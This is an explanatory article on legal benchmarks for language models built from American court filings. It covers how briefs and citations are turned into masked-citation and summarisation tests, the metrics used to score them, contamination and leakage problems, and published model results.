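# Legal benchmarks for language models built from court filings

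## Briefs, dockets and citations, and how a test is made from them

Legal benchmarks are standard tests of how well language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do the work of lawyers. Since 2021 researchers have made such tests from court documents. In many of them, a model must supply a hidden part of a document, such as the heading of a section of argument or the name of a case the lawyer relied on. In others, it must summarise a whole lawsuit or pick out the false citations in a lawyer's argument. Most of the documents come from courts in the United States, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing what American lawyers file and why.

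### From complaint to opinion

In an invented dispute, a bakery in Ohio buys an oven from a manufacturer in Indiana, and the oven catches fire and does $400,000 of damage. Because the parties come from different states and the sum exceeds $75,000, the bakery may sue in a federal court. Its lawyer files a complaint. According to the U.S. Courts page *Civil Cases*, the complaint describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has the power to hear the case and asks for relief, which here is money. The manufacturer's lawyer generally has 21 days to file an answer. The lawyer can also file a motion (a request for a ruling) to dismiss the case, for instance because the law recognises no such claim.

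The two sides then begin discovery, in which they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. This material does not automatically enter the trial record, so someone who later reads the filings sees the arguments and only some of the evidence. After discovery, the manufacturer moves for summary judgment. It argues that no disputed fact requires a trial and that the law clearly favours it, because a clause in the sales contract limits what it owes to the price of the oven. According to U.S. Courts, the usual exchange consists of the motion, a response from the other side and a reply. The judge grants the motion and explains why in an opinion. The vast majority of civil cases end before trial, through either a ruling like this one or a settlement, whose terms often stay private.

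The bakery appeals, which makes it the appellant and the manufacturer the appellee. The court of appeals hears no witnesses and takes no new evidence. The bakery's lawyer writes a brief arguing that the trial judge made a legal error. The manufacturer's lawyer answers with a brief arguing that the ruling was right, or that any error made no difference, and the bakery's lawyer may reply. Three judges then decide the appeal. According to U.S. Courts, judges decide more than 80 percent of federal appeals on the written briefs alone. They usually issue an opinion that applies precedents, which are similar cases that the same court or the Supreme Court has already decided. Trial courts in that region must follow the decision, and lawyers in later cases will cite it. The loser can petition the Supreme Court, which hears argument in fewer than 100 cases a year.

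Throughout a case, the clerk of the court keeps a docket, the dated list of everything the parties file and the judges decide. Under the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, as printed in the University of Iowa's *Title VII. General Provisions (Rules 25-48)*, a judgment takes effect as "entered" only when the clerk notes it on the docket. Test builders can use the docket as an index that links each brief to the brief it answers and to the opinion that followed. Federal dockets are in one online system, PACER. State courts, which hear most American lawsuits, have no equivalent, so the tests use mostly federal cases.

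### What a brief contains

A brief "on the merits" is a party's argument about how the court should decide the questions in the case. Lawyers also write briefs about whether the Supreme Court should take a case. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rules of the Court* (2026), a merits brief must contain, in order, the questions, a table of contents and a table of every authority cited, the basis of the court's jurisdiction, the legal texts at issue, the facts, a summary of the argument, the argument itself, and a conclusion that states the relief the party wants. The limit is 13,000 words. The courts of appeals have much the same requirements.

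The argument takes up most of the brief, and its headings reappear in the table of contents. The bakery's might run like this:

- I. The liability clause does not cover fire damage.
  - A. The clause mentions only the cost of repairing or replacing the oven.
  - B. Courts read an unclear clause against the company that drafted it.
- II. If the clause does cover fire damage, the court should not enforce it.
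  - A. The manufacturer knew of the faulty thermostat before the sale.
    - 1. Two earlier customers had reported fires.
    - 2. The manufacturer's own engineer had recommended a recall.
  - B. A seller cannot escape liability by contract for a danger it concealed.
- III. The trial judge decided a disputed question of fact without a trial.

Each heading makes an assertion in a full sentence, and the nesting shows how the argument fits together. Part II matters only if Part I fails. Within Part II, heading A supplies a fact and heading B supplies the legal rule that makes the fact matter, so a careful reader could tell roughly what was missing if B were removed. The Supreme Court's rules require only "proper headings", so this style is a convention among lawyers. The convention is strong enough that the rules include a warning against merely repeating the headings in the summary of the argument.

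People and organisations outside the lawsuit can also file briefs, each as an amicus curiae, Latin for "friend of the court". In the oven case, an amicus might be a trade association of restaurants or a state government. In the courts of appeals, a private amicus needs the consent of all parties or the court's permission. The Supreme Court welcomes an amicus brief that raises relevant matter the parties have left out, and regards any other as a burden. An amicus may skip the statement of facts and go straight from its interest in the case to the argument, in at most 8,000 words, or 9,000 for government bodies. A footnote on the first page must disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and who paid for it. A collection that mixes party and amicus briefs therefore contains many documents that address only one part of a dispute and omit the facts.

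### What a citation contains

American lawyers cite cases in an abbreviated form that dates from the era of printed volumes. *The Indigo Book* (2023), a manual of legal citation, uses *Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc.* as an example. After the case name, the citation continues "88 F. Supp. 2d 116, 127 (S.D.N.Y. 1999)".

| Part | In the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc. | The first-named party on each side |
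| Volume | 88 | Which volume of the series |
| Reporter | F. Supp. 2d | Federal Supplement, Second Series, which prints trial-court opinions |
| First page | 116 | Where the opinion begins |
| Pincite | 127 | The exact page the lawyer relies on |
| Court | S.D.N.Y. | Federal trial court for the Southern District of New York |
| Year | 1999 | When the court decided the case |

A program can use the volume, reporter and first page in a citation to match it to the text of an opinion. Someone must still read page 127 to determine whether the opinion supports the lawyer's sentence.

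A lawyer may also put a signal in front of the citation to show how the case bears on the sentence before it. No signal means the case directly makes the same point. "See" means the case clearly supports the point, but the reader must take a step of inference. "But see" introduces a case that goes against it, so a test-maker who treats every citation as support for the preceding sentence will mislabel these. The citation may also include the case's later history. A longer form of the Pepsico citation, for example, adds that a court of appeals affirmed the decision in 2000. If that court had reversed the decision, a lawyer citing it would be relying on bad law, and the shorter form would not show this.

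### Turning a filing into a test question

Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes benchmarks as standard tests that run the same way on every model, so that people can compare results over time. Each question has an input for the model and usually a reference answer that the model doesn't see. A metric then compares the model's output with the reference answer and produces a number.

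The bakery's brief would yield several questions. A test maker could give the model the text under heading I.A and have it write the heading, with the lawyer's heading as the reference answer. The test maker could also remove II.B from the table of contents and have the model supply it, with the original II.B as the reference answer. A third question could replace the citation after a sentence in the argument with a blank (a masked citation) and have the model search a fixed collection of cases (the retrieval corpus) for the case originally cited.

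Expert time makes legal tests expensive, and filings are appealing mostly because they supply answers that test builders don't have to pay a lawyer to write. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) drew more than 23,000 heading questions and 91,000 citation questions from about 3,700 Supreme Court briefs, but the team could not afford to have a few legal experts rate each model response.

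A reference answer of this kind only records what an advocate wrote. The manufacturer's lawyer would head the opposing section "The liability clause covers fire damage." Both headings could enter the same benchmark as reference answers, though they cannot both be right about the contract. This does little harm when the task is to summarise a section, because whether a heading is faithful depends only on the section's text. But a faithful heading can still be weak. When Woo and colleagues had a language model grade the lawyers' headings from 1 to 5, about 43 percent scored 3 or lower, and the researchers dropped those questions from the final summarisation set. The grader may have been too harsh, but these were briefs to the country's highest court, where one would expect good writing.

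Citations are harder to test because several decisions may support the same sentence, and a model that names a sound case other than the lawyer's scores zero on that question. Studies of judges' citations offer some indirect evidence that competent people working on the same dispute often choose different authorities. Bennardo and Chew (2019), in *Citation Stickiness*, traced the 7,552 cases that judges cited in 325 federal appeals and found that more than half appeared in neither side's briefs. Kirschenfeld and Chew (2021), in *Citation Stickiness, Computer-Assisted Legal Research, and the Universe of Thinkable Thoughts*, give the share that did appear as 49 percent. In one appeal, the judges cited 33 cases, 31 of which no party had mentioned; in another, all eleven came from the briefs. These figures don't prove that the lawyers chose badly. Judges sometimes decide on a point the parties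 barely argued, and Bennardo and Chew decline to rank the briefs or the decisions on these numbers alone.

Using public documents also creates a risk of contamination, which occurs when test material is also in the text a model was trained on. Developers train language models on huge collections of internet text, which may well include briefs from court websites, and a model may then reproduce an answer from that text. The usual check is to repeat the test on documents too recent to have been used in training. Woo and colleagues assembled 168 briefs from February 2025 or later for this purpose. New briefs only partly solve the problem for citations, because lawyers reuse stock sentences. The standard for summary judgment, for example, appears in countless older filings with the same few cases cited for it, so a model that has learned the pairing can fill in the missing citation in a new brief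 without any search. An experienced litigator could do so too, so the success is real, but it is poor evidence that the model can find a case it did not learn in training.

### How the scores work

Suppose a brief contains 50 citations, of which 10 are false, and a model flags 12 as false, 8 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of false citations that the model caught, here 8 of 10, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.73, and drops sharply if either one is low. Accuracy, the share of all 50 citations that the model classified correctly, can mislead because a model that never flags anything would be 80 percent accurate on this brief while catching none of the false citations.

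Searches for a masked citation need other measures, because the model or search program returns a ranked list. Suppose the right case ranks first for one question, third for a second, eighth for a third and outside the top ten for a fourth. Recall at k is the share of questions with the right case among the first k results, so recall at 1 is 0.25, recall at 5 is 0.50 and recall at 10 is 0.75. Mean reciprocal rank averages 1 divided by the position of the right case, with zero for a miss, which here gives (1 + 1/3 + 1/8 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.36. A related measure, nDCG, reduces the credit more gently when the right case ranks lower. With one right case per question, the credit is 1 ÷ log₂(position + 1), which averages 0.45 over the same four questions.

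Headings and summaries are free text, and two good ones may share few words. Older metrics such as ROUGE score them by word overlap, which can be high even when two sentences contradict each other. All six words of "The clause does bar the claim" appear in the seven-word sentence "The clause does not bar the claim", so the F1 for shared words is 0.92. Many researchers now use an LLM judge instead, which is a language model that grades other models' output against written instructions.

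Two graders, human or machine, may disagree, and Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. Two lawyers might each sort 100 citations into "supports the point" and "does not", with each saying "supports" 80 times. If they both say "supports" for 70 citations and "does not" for 10, they agree 80 percent of the time. Two people who said "supports" 80 percent of the time at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. When lawyers agree this weakly, a small difference between two models' scores may reflect who did the grading.

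All of these are averages over many questions or measures of the people who grade them, but a lawyer files one brief at a time. Suppose two models each check 20 briefs with 20 citations apiece, and each makes 20 mistakes, for an average of 95 percent correct. The first makes one mistake in every brief, and the second makes all its mistakes in a single brief. An all-pass score, which gives credit only when every part of an answer is right, would be 0 percent for the first model and 95 percent for the second. If mistakes fall independently, a model that is right on 95 percent of citations has about a 21 percent chance of making no mistakes in a brief with 30 citations. At 99 percent per citation, the chance is 74 percent. A lawyer who reads every cited case before filing may still save time with such a model. A pro se litigant, someone who conducts a case without a lawyer, often has nobody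 to do that reading, so the all-pass score is more relevant to them.

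## 2021 to 2024: tests built from judges' opinions by hiding citations

Early test builders used judges' opinions mainly because they could get them in bulk. Harvard Law School's Caselaw Access Project scanned almost seven million published opinions from American federal and state courts, and researchers can get the text of each one with its court, date and citations. No similar collection of briefs existed. *AutoLAW* (Mahari, 2021) describes a tool to help lawyers find cases for their briefs. Mahari built it from opinions because briefs "cannot be readily obtained en masse in a machine readable format". *Pile of Law* (2022), a large collection of legal text for training models, included court filings, but the main citation tests up to 2024 still used opinions.

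Judges' opinions are a reasonable substitute for lawyers' filings up to a point, because both state a rule, cite a case for it and apply it to the facts. But lawyers write to win a case rather than to explain a decision, and Bennardo and Chew found that they often cite different cases than judges do.

### How to hide a citation

Hou, Weller and colleagues (2024) describe the method in the most detail in *CLERC*. For example, an opinion might say that a party can win summary judgment by showing that the other side has no evidence, and cite *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett* for this. Turning the passage into a test question takes six steps.

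1. A program finds the citation by its pattern of volume, reporter and page. Hou and colleagues used eyecite, an open-source program that recognises the citation forms in the Caselaw Access Project.
2. The program cuts out a window of text around the citation. Hou and colleagues tried windows of 100 to 1,000 words and settled on 300, because longer ones brought in material on other points and made the right case harder to find.
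3. The program deletes the citation and the sentence it belongs to, which leaves a masked citation.
4. The test builder deals with anything else that gives the answer away, such as a quotation from the cited case.
5. The program links the deleted citation to the full text of the case. *Marbury v. Madison*, for instance, appears in opinions as "5 U.S. 137", "1 Cranch 137" and "2 L. Ed. 60", and all three must lead to the same document.
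6. A model or search program ranks the candidate cases by how well they fit the window, and the score is usually recall at k. The standard point of comparison is BM25, a long-established search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

Step 4 is the hardest to get right. Judges quote the case they cite about a third of the time, so a search for the quoted words could reveal the source. An exact search by Hou and colleagues found only 16 percent of the quotations, partly because judges alter what they quote. At least a quarter of the quotations contained changes in square brackets, such as "the [Wage] Act" where the original has "the Act". A BM25 search on the quoted words alone put the right case among the first 1,000 results for 67 percent of the quotations. Hou and colleagues therefore separated windows with a quotation from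 those without one. They also made two versions of each window, one without the target citation and one without any case citations.

The main test uses windows without a quotation and leaves the neighbouring citations in. Removing those too lowers BM25's recall at 1,000 from 48.3 to 43.9 percent, so they help. Leaving them in is realistic if the test is meant to represent a lawyer adding one more case to a nearly finished paragraph, but it may make the test too easy if it is meant to represent the start of research, when the lawyer has no other citations to see. The deletion is also imperfect. In a manual check of 1,000 sentences, the program had correctly identified and removed 87.8 percent.

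### AutoLAW, LePaRD and CLERC

Mahari found 13.8 million citations in 1.7 million federal opinions, and 7.4 million of them included a quoted passage. After matching the quotations to their sources, Mahari kept the 5,000 passages that judges quoted most often. These were under 0.5 percent of the distinct passages but accounted for 19 percent of the quotations. LEGAL-BERT, a small language model already trained on legal text, had to pick the missing passage from these 5,000. It was given the 300 characters on either side of the missing quotation and the first and last 300 characters of the opinion, without the name of the cited case. The right passage was among its top ten choices for 96 percent of the test examples.

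That high score covers only the easiest part of the problem, because every possible answer was a passage that judges had quoted at least 26 times, which gave the model many examples of each. Even among these passages, it did better on those quoted more often. Its F1 was 0.71 when passages were weighted by frequency and 0.56 when they were weighted equally.

Mahari also tested the model on two real briefs, giving it a few sentences from each as a summary. One was the government's Supreme Court brief in the appeal of Jeffrey Skilling, the former Enron executive. Seven of the model's ten suggested passages were relevant, and the brief cited three of those seven. For the other brief, about the rights of a foreigner stopped at the border, seven of ten suggestions were again relevant, and the brief cited one. Two briefs are too few to establish a success rate, but they show how much the result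 depends on the scoring method. Across both briefs, 70 percent of the suggestions were relevant, but only 20 percent were passages the lawyers had cited.

Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023) built *LePaRD*, a much larger dataset, from the same source. They searched the 1.7 million opinions for quotations of more than five words and found 15.8 million, many of them from witnesses, exhibits or books. They matched 4.3 million of these quotations to 1.8 million different sentences in earlier opinions. The model is given up to 300 words before a quotation and must find the sentence the judge quoted next. A licensed attorney checked 100 random examples and judged that in 99 the preceding text was enough to show why the quoted sentence was relevant.

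When the candidates were the 10,000 most quoted sentences, BM25 ranked the right one in its top ten for only 20 percent of questions, because the judge's lead-in and the quotation often share few words. The best model treated each sentence as a fixed answer option, as AutoLAW's model did, and reached 59 percent. Its score fell to 39 percent with 50,000 candidates. Such a model needs retraining whenever courts issue new decisions, and it has few examples to learn from for the 64 percent of passages that judges quoted only once.

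Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *GuRE*, later improved on these results by having a language model write the passage it expected and then searching for that text. In their setup, with 10,000 candidates, this raised BM25's recall at 10 from 28 to 62 percent. The model's drafts overlapped so heavily with the real passages that it had probably memorised many of them. It had trained on 90 percent of the data, in which popular passages recur many times, and it did best on those that recur most.

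Hou and colleagues dropped the restriction to popular passages. In CLERC, the search covers 1.84 million federal case documents, from the earliest up to September 2021, and the target is the whole case. BM25 found the right case in its first ten results for 11.7 percent of the 2,851 test questions. Ready-made neural search models, which compare texts by learned representations of their meaning, did worse. A version of LEGAL-BERT that Hou and colleagues trained on CLERC's own examples reached 23.2 percent. In one failed search, the masked passage concerned inadequate answers to a company called Elk Run during discovery. BM25's top result was a case containing "Elk Run" 45 times, and the next contained "boilerplate", another word from the passage, 67 times.

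| Dataset | Text the model sees | Candidates | Best recall at 10 in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLAW (2021) | 300 characters on each side, plus the start and end of the opinion | 5,000 passages | 96% |
| LePaRD (2023) | Up to 300 words before the quotation | 10,000 passages | 59% |
| LePaRD (2023) | The same | 50,000 passages | 39% |
| CLERC (2024) | 300 words around the citation | 1.84 million cases | 23% |

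The scores fall mostly because the task gets harder, so comparing them does not measure progress. All of these models are also tiny by 2026 standards.

CLERC also has a writing task, in which a model must continue an opinion with a paragraph of legal analysis. When GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, had the text of the cases the judge cited, its paragraphs included 90 percent of them, and 6 percent of its citations came from elsewhere. Without those texts, it included 3 percent of the judge's cases, and 71 percent of its citations came from elsewhere. Hou and colleagues call these outside citations hallucinations, but the measure also penalises citations of real cases. In their example, GPT-4o loses credit for citing *Haines v. Kerner*, a real Supreme Court decision on the point at issue. Conversely, Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, got full credit for citing the same case as the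 judge, even though it attached the case to a different legal point.

### Leaks, later cases and popular cases

A score can be too high because the answer is still visible in the question. Mahari and colleagues show the model only the text before a quotation. This usually hides the source, because American lawyers tend to put the citation after the quoted words, but sometimes the citation comes first. In a LePaRD example that Kim and colleagues print, the question is almost entirely a citation to *Thompson Medical Co. v. Pfizer*, and the missing passage is the quotation from that case.

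The effect of such leaks varies with the search method and the target of the search. Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza (2026) tested this in *LegalPincite*, using judgments of the European Union's Court of Justice, whose numbered paragraphs make exact citations easy to trace. When they removed case names and numbers from the questions, one word-based search method's nDCG at 10 for finding the cited case fell from 0.657 to 0.557, while another's fell only from 0.622 to 0.604. When the target was the exact paragraph, removing the same information raised the scores, perhaps because the names and numbers had been interfering with the search.

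Dates are another source of error. Suppose a judge decides the bakery's case in 2024 and cites a decision from 1998. A search program can index the 1998 decision by its own text and by the descriptions of it in opinions that cite it. These descriptions help because later judges often summarise the point better than the original did. But if the index includes opinions from 2025, the program is using descriptions written after the judge chose which case to cite. Some may even paraphrase the bakery decision.

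*Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* (Liu, Liu and Tan, 2026) measured the effect of this temporal leakage on CLERC and *ECtHR-PCR* (2024), a collection of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights in which the right answers are also the cases the court cited. On the European validation questions, BM25 had a recall at 1,000 of 69.4 percent. Adding descriptions from citing cases of any date raised it to 87.4 percent, while adding only those that predated the question raised it to 84.8. Later cases therefore supplied 2.7 of the 18.1 points gained, or about 15 percent. On CLERC's development questions, recall was 93.3 percent with descriptions from any year and 88.4 with only those from earlier years. CLERC records only the year of a decision, so part of that difference comes from legitimate citations earlier in the same year.

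These figures are for Liu and colleagues' own search method, so the published CLERC scores are not necessarily inflated by the same amount. Hou and colleagues ran BM25 on only the text of each case. The later cases in the collection mostly make the task harder, because they add wrong answers that the judge could not have cited. Even without any leak, descriptions from earlier cases raised recall at 1,000 on CLERC's test questions from 54.1 to 70.2 percent.

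A model can score well with little legal understanding by favoring frequently cited cases or passages. In LePaRD, the most quoted 1 percent of passages account for 18 percent of quotations. Mahari and colleagues suspected that earlier citation-prediction models had identified the topic of a passage and then returned the most cited cases on that topic. Liu and colleagues tested a simpler method, ranking cases only by how often other cases had cited them. On the European test, this gave a recall at 1,000 of 39 percent, against 62 percent for BM25, but 1,000 results cover a good part of that collection, which has only about 15,700 cases. On CLERC the same method reached 9 percent, far above the 0.05 percent or so expected from 1,000 random cases, but adding citation counts to BM25 brought no improvement. Popularity is thus a weak explanation for the CLERC results. It matters more for AutoLAW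 and the main LePaRD tests, which include only the most quoted passages.

Liu and colleagues also tried to reproduce CLERC's best published result, a recall at 1,000 of 68.5 percent for the specially trained LEGAL-BERT, but got 61.6 with the released model. They could not identify the cause because the release did not include instructions for converting the text into the model's input, and they do not treat their failure as evidence against the original number. They exactly reproduced the score of 48.3 for BM25, an ordinary word search, and then raised it to 54.1 by adjusting its two settings on separate questions. The trained model's advantage over BM25 is 7.5 points on their figures, compared with about 20 in the original paper.

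Test questions can also become less useful as they age, even when they include no cases later than the opinion being tested. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, rebuilt CLERC as 140,000 yes-or-no questions from 2006 to 2019. Each pairs a masked passage with a candidate case no later than the opinion containing the passage. They tested 19 open-weight models on these questions combined with 11 datasets from other fields. The score on the most recent year predicted the next year's score with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years. If law follows the general pattern, a test whose opinions end in 2021 poorly predicts how a model will handle the cases of 2026.

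### Why the judge's citation is not the only right answer

All these tests treat the judge's choice as correct and everything else as wrong. The best argument for this is that each choice is an expert decision made in a real case, and the archives hold millions of them. Mahari and colleagues add that a sentence a judge has quoted is less likely to be a passing remark with no binding force. The attorney's check suggests that the labels are seldom wrong, but it did not cover whether other passages would have worked equally well.

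In data from Rampisela and colleagues, two legal experts judged whether paragraphs that a search model ranked highly for a given passage stated the same rule as the passage. The development part of the dataset has 409 pairs that both experts considered relevant, but the court had cited the paragraph in only 78 of them. A search program that returned any of the other 331 would get no credit for them under a test based only on citations. A low score on a masked-citation test therefore does not prove that a program's results are useless. The experts did not always agree (kappa 0.42), so replacing citations with expert judgments would not produce a clean answer key.

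The problem gets worse as the target gets narrower. *UK-PRBENCH* (2026) extends the method to 64,284 British judgments and makes the target a single paragraph. Its wrong answers include other paragraphs from the same precedent, some of which may deal with a related issue. This is a good test of whether a model can find the exact paragraph cited, but a lawyer might accept a neighbouring one. The "no" cases in Thomas and colleagues' version of CLERC have a similar flaw. Each is the highest-ranked BM25 result that is neither the cited case nor the opinion itself, and nobody checked whether it would support the passage.

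A judge may also cite a case because colleagues always cite it or because it came up first in a search. Rampisela and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which judges cite the top results of existing search tools and test builders then use those citations to grade new tools. A new tool would then score well for imitating the old ones and lose points for finding a better but neglected case.

The questions are unlike what a lawyer types into a search box. A CLERC question is 300 words of a judge's finished reasoning, written after the research was done. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) classes both LePaRD and CLERC as lacking real queries and manually verified answers. The queries in its own dataset average about nine words. The European human-rights test is closer to the situation at the start of a case, because it gives the program only the facts, not the court's reasoning.

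Even if a program always found the case the judge cited, a lawyer would still have to check whether it could be relied on. A ruling by a trial court in Massachusetts does not bind one in Oregon, and a case may have been overruled since the judge cited it. LePaRD includes the court and date of each decision so that researchers can account for this, but recall at k does not. If the case the judge cited comes second, the score at k = 10 is the same whether the case ranked first is a sound alternative or one that no lawyer could safely cite.

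## 2022 to 2026: summarising the documents of a whole lawsuit

The citation tests cover one passage at a time. Someone who takes over a lawsuit, or reports on it for a newspaper, has to work out what happened across years of filings and rulings. Writing a heading for one section of a brief is a small version of that task. In the full version, a model reads everything from the complaint to the settlement, much of it written by opponents who disagree about the facts, and summarises what happened in a page or two.

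### Multi-LexSum

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a University of Michigan project, publishes documents from large civil rights lawsuits, with summaries for lawyers, reporters and the general public. *Multi-LexSum* (Shen, Lo and colleagues, 2022) turned this archive into a dataset of 4,539 federal cases, with about 40,000 documents and 9,280 summaries. The documents average more than 75,000 words per case. Every case has a long summary, averaging about 650 words. About 70 percent also have a one-paragraph summary of around 130 words, and just over a third have a one-sentence summary of about 25 words, written for Twitter.

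Lawyers and trained law students write the summaries. The writer starts with the docket, which may have hundreds of entries, and picks about eight documents that record the major events. The writer then follows a checklist of facts to include, such as the filing date, the judge's name, what the plaintiff wants and the date of any settlement. A newly filed case takes an inexperienced student an hour or two, and a more developed one takes two to four hours. An experienced attorney may need ten hours or more for an unusually complex case. Someone with more training reviews each draft, usually by checking it for gaps and implausible events rather than going through the docket again.

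This procedure affects what the dataset can test. Writers always keep the first complaint, settlements and judges' opinions, but they leave out most motions and briefs once a ruling has resolved them. An average case therefore has 3.3 opinions and orders and only 1.7 motions, briefs and similar filings. An expert has also already selected the documents that models receive, so the dataset doesn't test that difficult part of the job. The Clearinghouse covers only cases that seek a change in policy or behaviour or that decide the rights of a group, so it would not include a dispute over money between two companies, like the bakery's. It is also more likely to include cases that the plaintiff won.

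The summarisation models of 2022 could process only a small part of a case's documents. BART and PEGASUS, two standard models of the time, accepted at most 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 1 percent of an average case. PRIMERA, which did best on the long summaries, accepted 4,096 tokens, and its summaries averaged 416 words, about a third shorter than the experts'. The models had more difficulty finding the relevant material than condensing it. When PEGASUS wrote the one-paragraph summary from an expert's long summary instead of from the documents, its ROUGE-2 score, which measures overlap in pairs of neighbouring words, rose from 19.9 to 35.6.

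Two Clearinghouse writers also tested BART on 40 new cases. Their early feedback was that the model invented basic facts, such as the filing date or the name of the court, and that correcting a summary would take longer than writing one. Shen and colleagues therefore made the task much easier by having the writers mark the relevant passages and the model draft one paragraph at a time from those passages alone. The drafts still scored an average of 0.43 on a scale from 0 (unusable) to 3 (no edits needed). On most ROUGE measures of word overlap, they did about as well as BART's summaries in the main test, so the ROUGE scores did not reflect how little use the drafts were.

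### From word overlap to a checklist

*CoPERLex* (2025), a paper on planning legal summaries around events, gives an example in which a model misdated a settlement. A lawsuit over sexual harassment at a furniture store began in August 2002 and ended in October 2003 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a court order. The model's summary dated the settlement to August 2002. The mistake barely lowers a word-overlap score because the expert's summary also contains that month and year, but a reader would think the case had ended in the month it began.

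An LLM judge that looks only at the writing can still miss factual errors. *MMLongBench* (2025), a general test of how models handle long inputs, includes Multi-LexSum summaries and has a judge score their fluency. A summary gets zero if it is incoherent, repetitive or incomplete, but the furniture-store summary could pass despite its wrong date. To check the facts, a judge must be given a list of what to look for.

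*ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) includes such a list for lawsuits. Its 11 tasks span nine fields, and one task is to summarise 100 civil rights cases averaging about 114,000 tokens each. Experts spent more than ten hours on a checklist of 26 items for this task. One language model extracts the 26 items from the expert's summary, and another extracts them from the summary under test. A language model then compares the two lists.

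Each item is scored all-or-nothing. Suppose the expert's summary of the bakery's case mentions four court rulings, and a model's summary mentions three, two of which match. The item scores zero for recall because the model missed some of the expert's rulings, and zero for precision because it included one that the expert didn't. On this scale, the 11 models had F1 scores between 2.8 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 16.5 (GPT-4o mini) out of 100 for the lawsuits. They wrote something relevant for more than 67 percent of the required checklist items across all 11 tasks, so a reader could easily mistake their summaries for thorough ones, but much of what they wrote was wrong or incomplete.

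Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a later version of *ExpertLongBench*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average across all tasks, 33.4. On the lawsuits it scored 25.4, and GPT-5 scored 27.2. These models were clearly better than those of the year before, but the strict scoring makes it hard to tell whether they got most of a case right or very little of it.

### How Gavel scores a summary

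Dou and Xu, in *Gavel* (2026), adapted the same checklist to give partial credit. Their 100 Clearinghouse cases fall into five length groups, from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. To reduce contamination, they chose 83 cases filed in 2025, though the other 17 are older. The focus on recent lawsuits skews the subject matter towards the powers of the president or a governor (34 cases) and immigration (21 cases).

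The 26 items fall into nine groups, which include basic facts, the legal claims, court rulings, decrees, settlements and the underlying events. For items with a single value, such as the filing date, a language model decides whether the two summaries agree, whether they differ, or whether one contains the other plus something more. Other items are lists, and the grader matches their entries one by one. In the bakery example, two of the three rulings in the model's summary match two of the four in the expert's. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.57, whereas the all-or-nothing rule gives a score of zero.

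A summary can also contain facts that fit none of the 26 items, such as how long the bakery had been in business. A grader breaks this leftover text into single facts, and Gavel scores them separately. The third part of the score is style. A grader rates from 1 to 5 how closely the summary resembles the expert's in its level of jargon, order of events, sentence structure, layout and way of citing cases. This measures similarity rather than quality, so a clearer summary than the expert's would lose points. The three parts combine as follows:

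overall = α × [(1 − r) × checklist + r × other facts] + (1 − α) × style

Here r is the share of the summary that falls outside the checklist, and α sets the weight of content relative to style. The team's baseline ranking uses α = 0.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average checklist score was 59.1. If a summary with that score had r = 0.2, and scored 30 for other facts and 40 for style (three values invented for illustration), its overall score would be 0.9 × (0.8 × 59.1 + 0.2 × 30) + 0.1 × 40, or about 52. The model's actual overall score was around 50, according to Dou and Xu's project page. The comparisons below use the checklist score, which is easier to interpret because it does not mix facts with style.

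### What the models left out

Dou and Xu tested 12 models, all from 2025, and their project page has no results for newer ones. The table gives the checklist results for eight of them. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Checklist F1 | Precision | Recall | Recall, shortest cases | Recall, longest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
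| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 million | 59.1 | 66.6 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 million | 56.9 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 50.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200,000 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 200,000 | 55.3 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 53.8 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 39.8 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 128,000 | 52.8 | 61.5 | 49.2 | 58.9 | 37.2 |
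| Gemma 3 27B | 128,000 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 37.8 | 50.2 | 24.1 |

Ten of the 12 models had higher precision than recall, and the team concludes that models mostly fail by omitting important information rather than inventing information. The evidence for omission is good, because an expert thought each missing fact worth including. The evidence about invention is weaker, because precision falls whenever a model includes something the expert's summary lacks, even if it is true.

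In one of the cases, a Palestinian woman in immigration detention argued that the government was punishing her for taking part in a protest. The expert's summary stops at July 1, 2025, when a magistrate judge had recommended her release and the district judge had not yet ruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both reported that on July 16 the district judge sent the matter back to the magistrate judge. The expert's summary omits this ruling, so a grader following the instructions will treat it as an extra. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision of 66.6 therefore does not mean it made up a third of what it wrote.

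Most models did worse as cases got longer because their recall fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall fell by almost 16 points from the shortest group to the longest, while its precision rose slightly. GPT-5 was an exception, with an F1 of 52.6 on the shortest cases and 55.4 on the longest. It averaged more than 800 words whatever the length of the case. That was about twice as much as the experts wrote for the shortest cases, which hurt its precision there, but it mattered less where the experts averaged 1,339 words.

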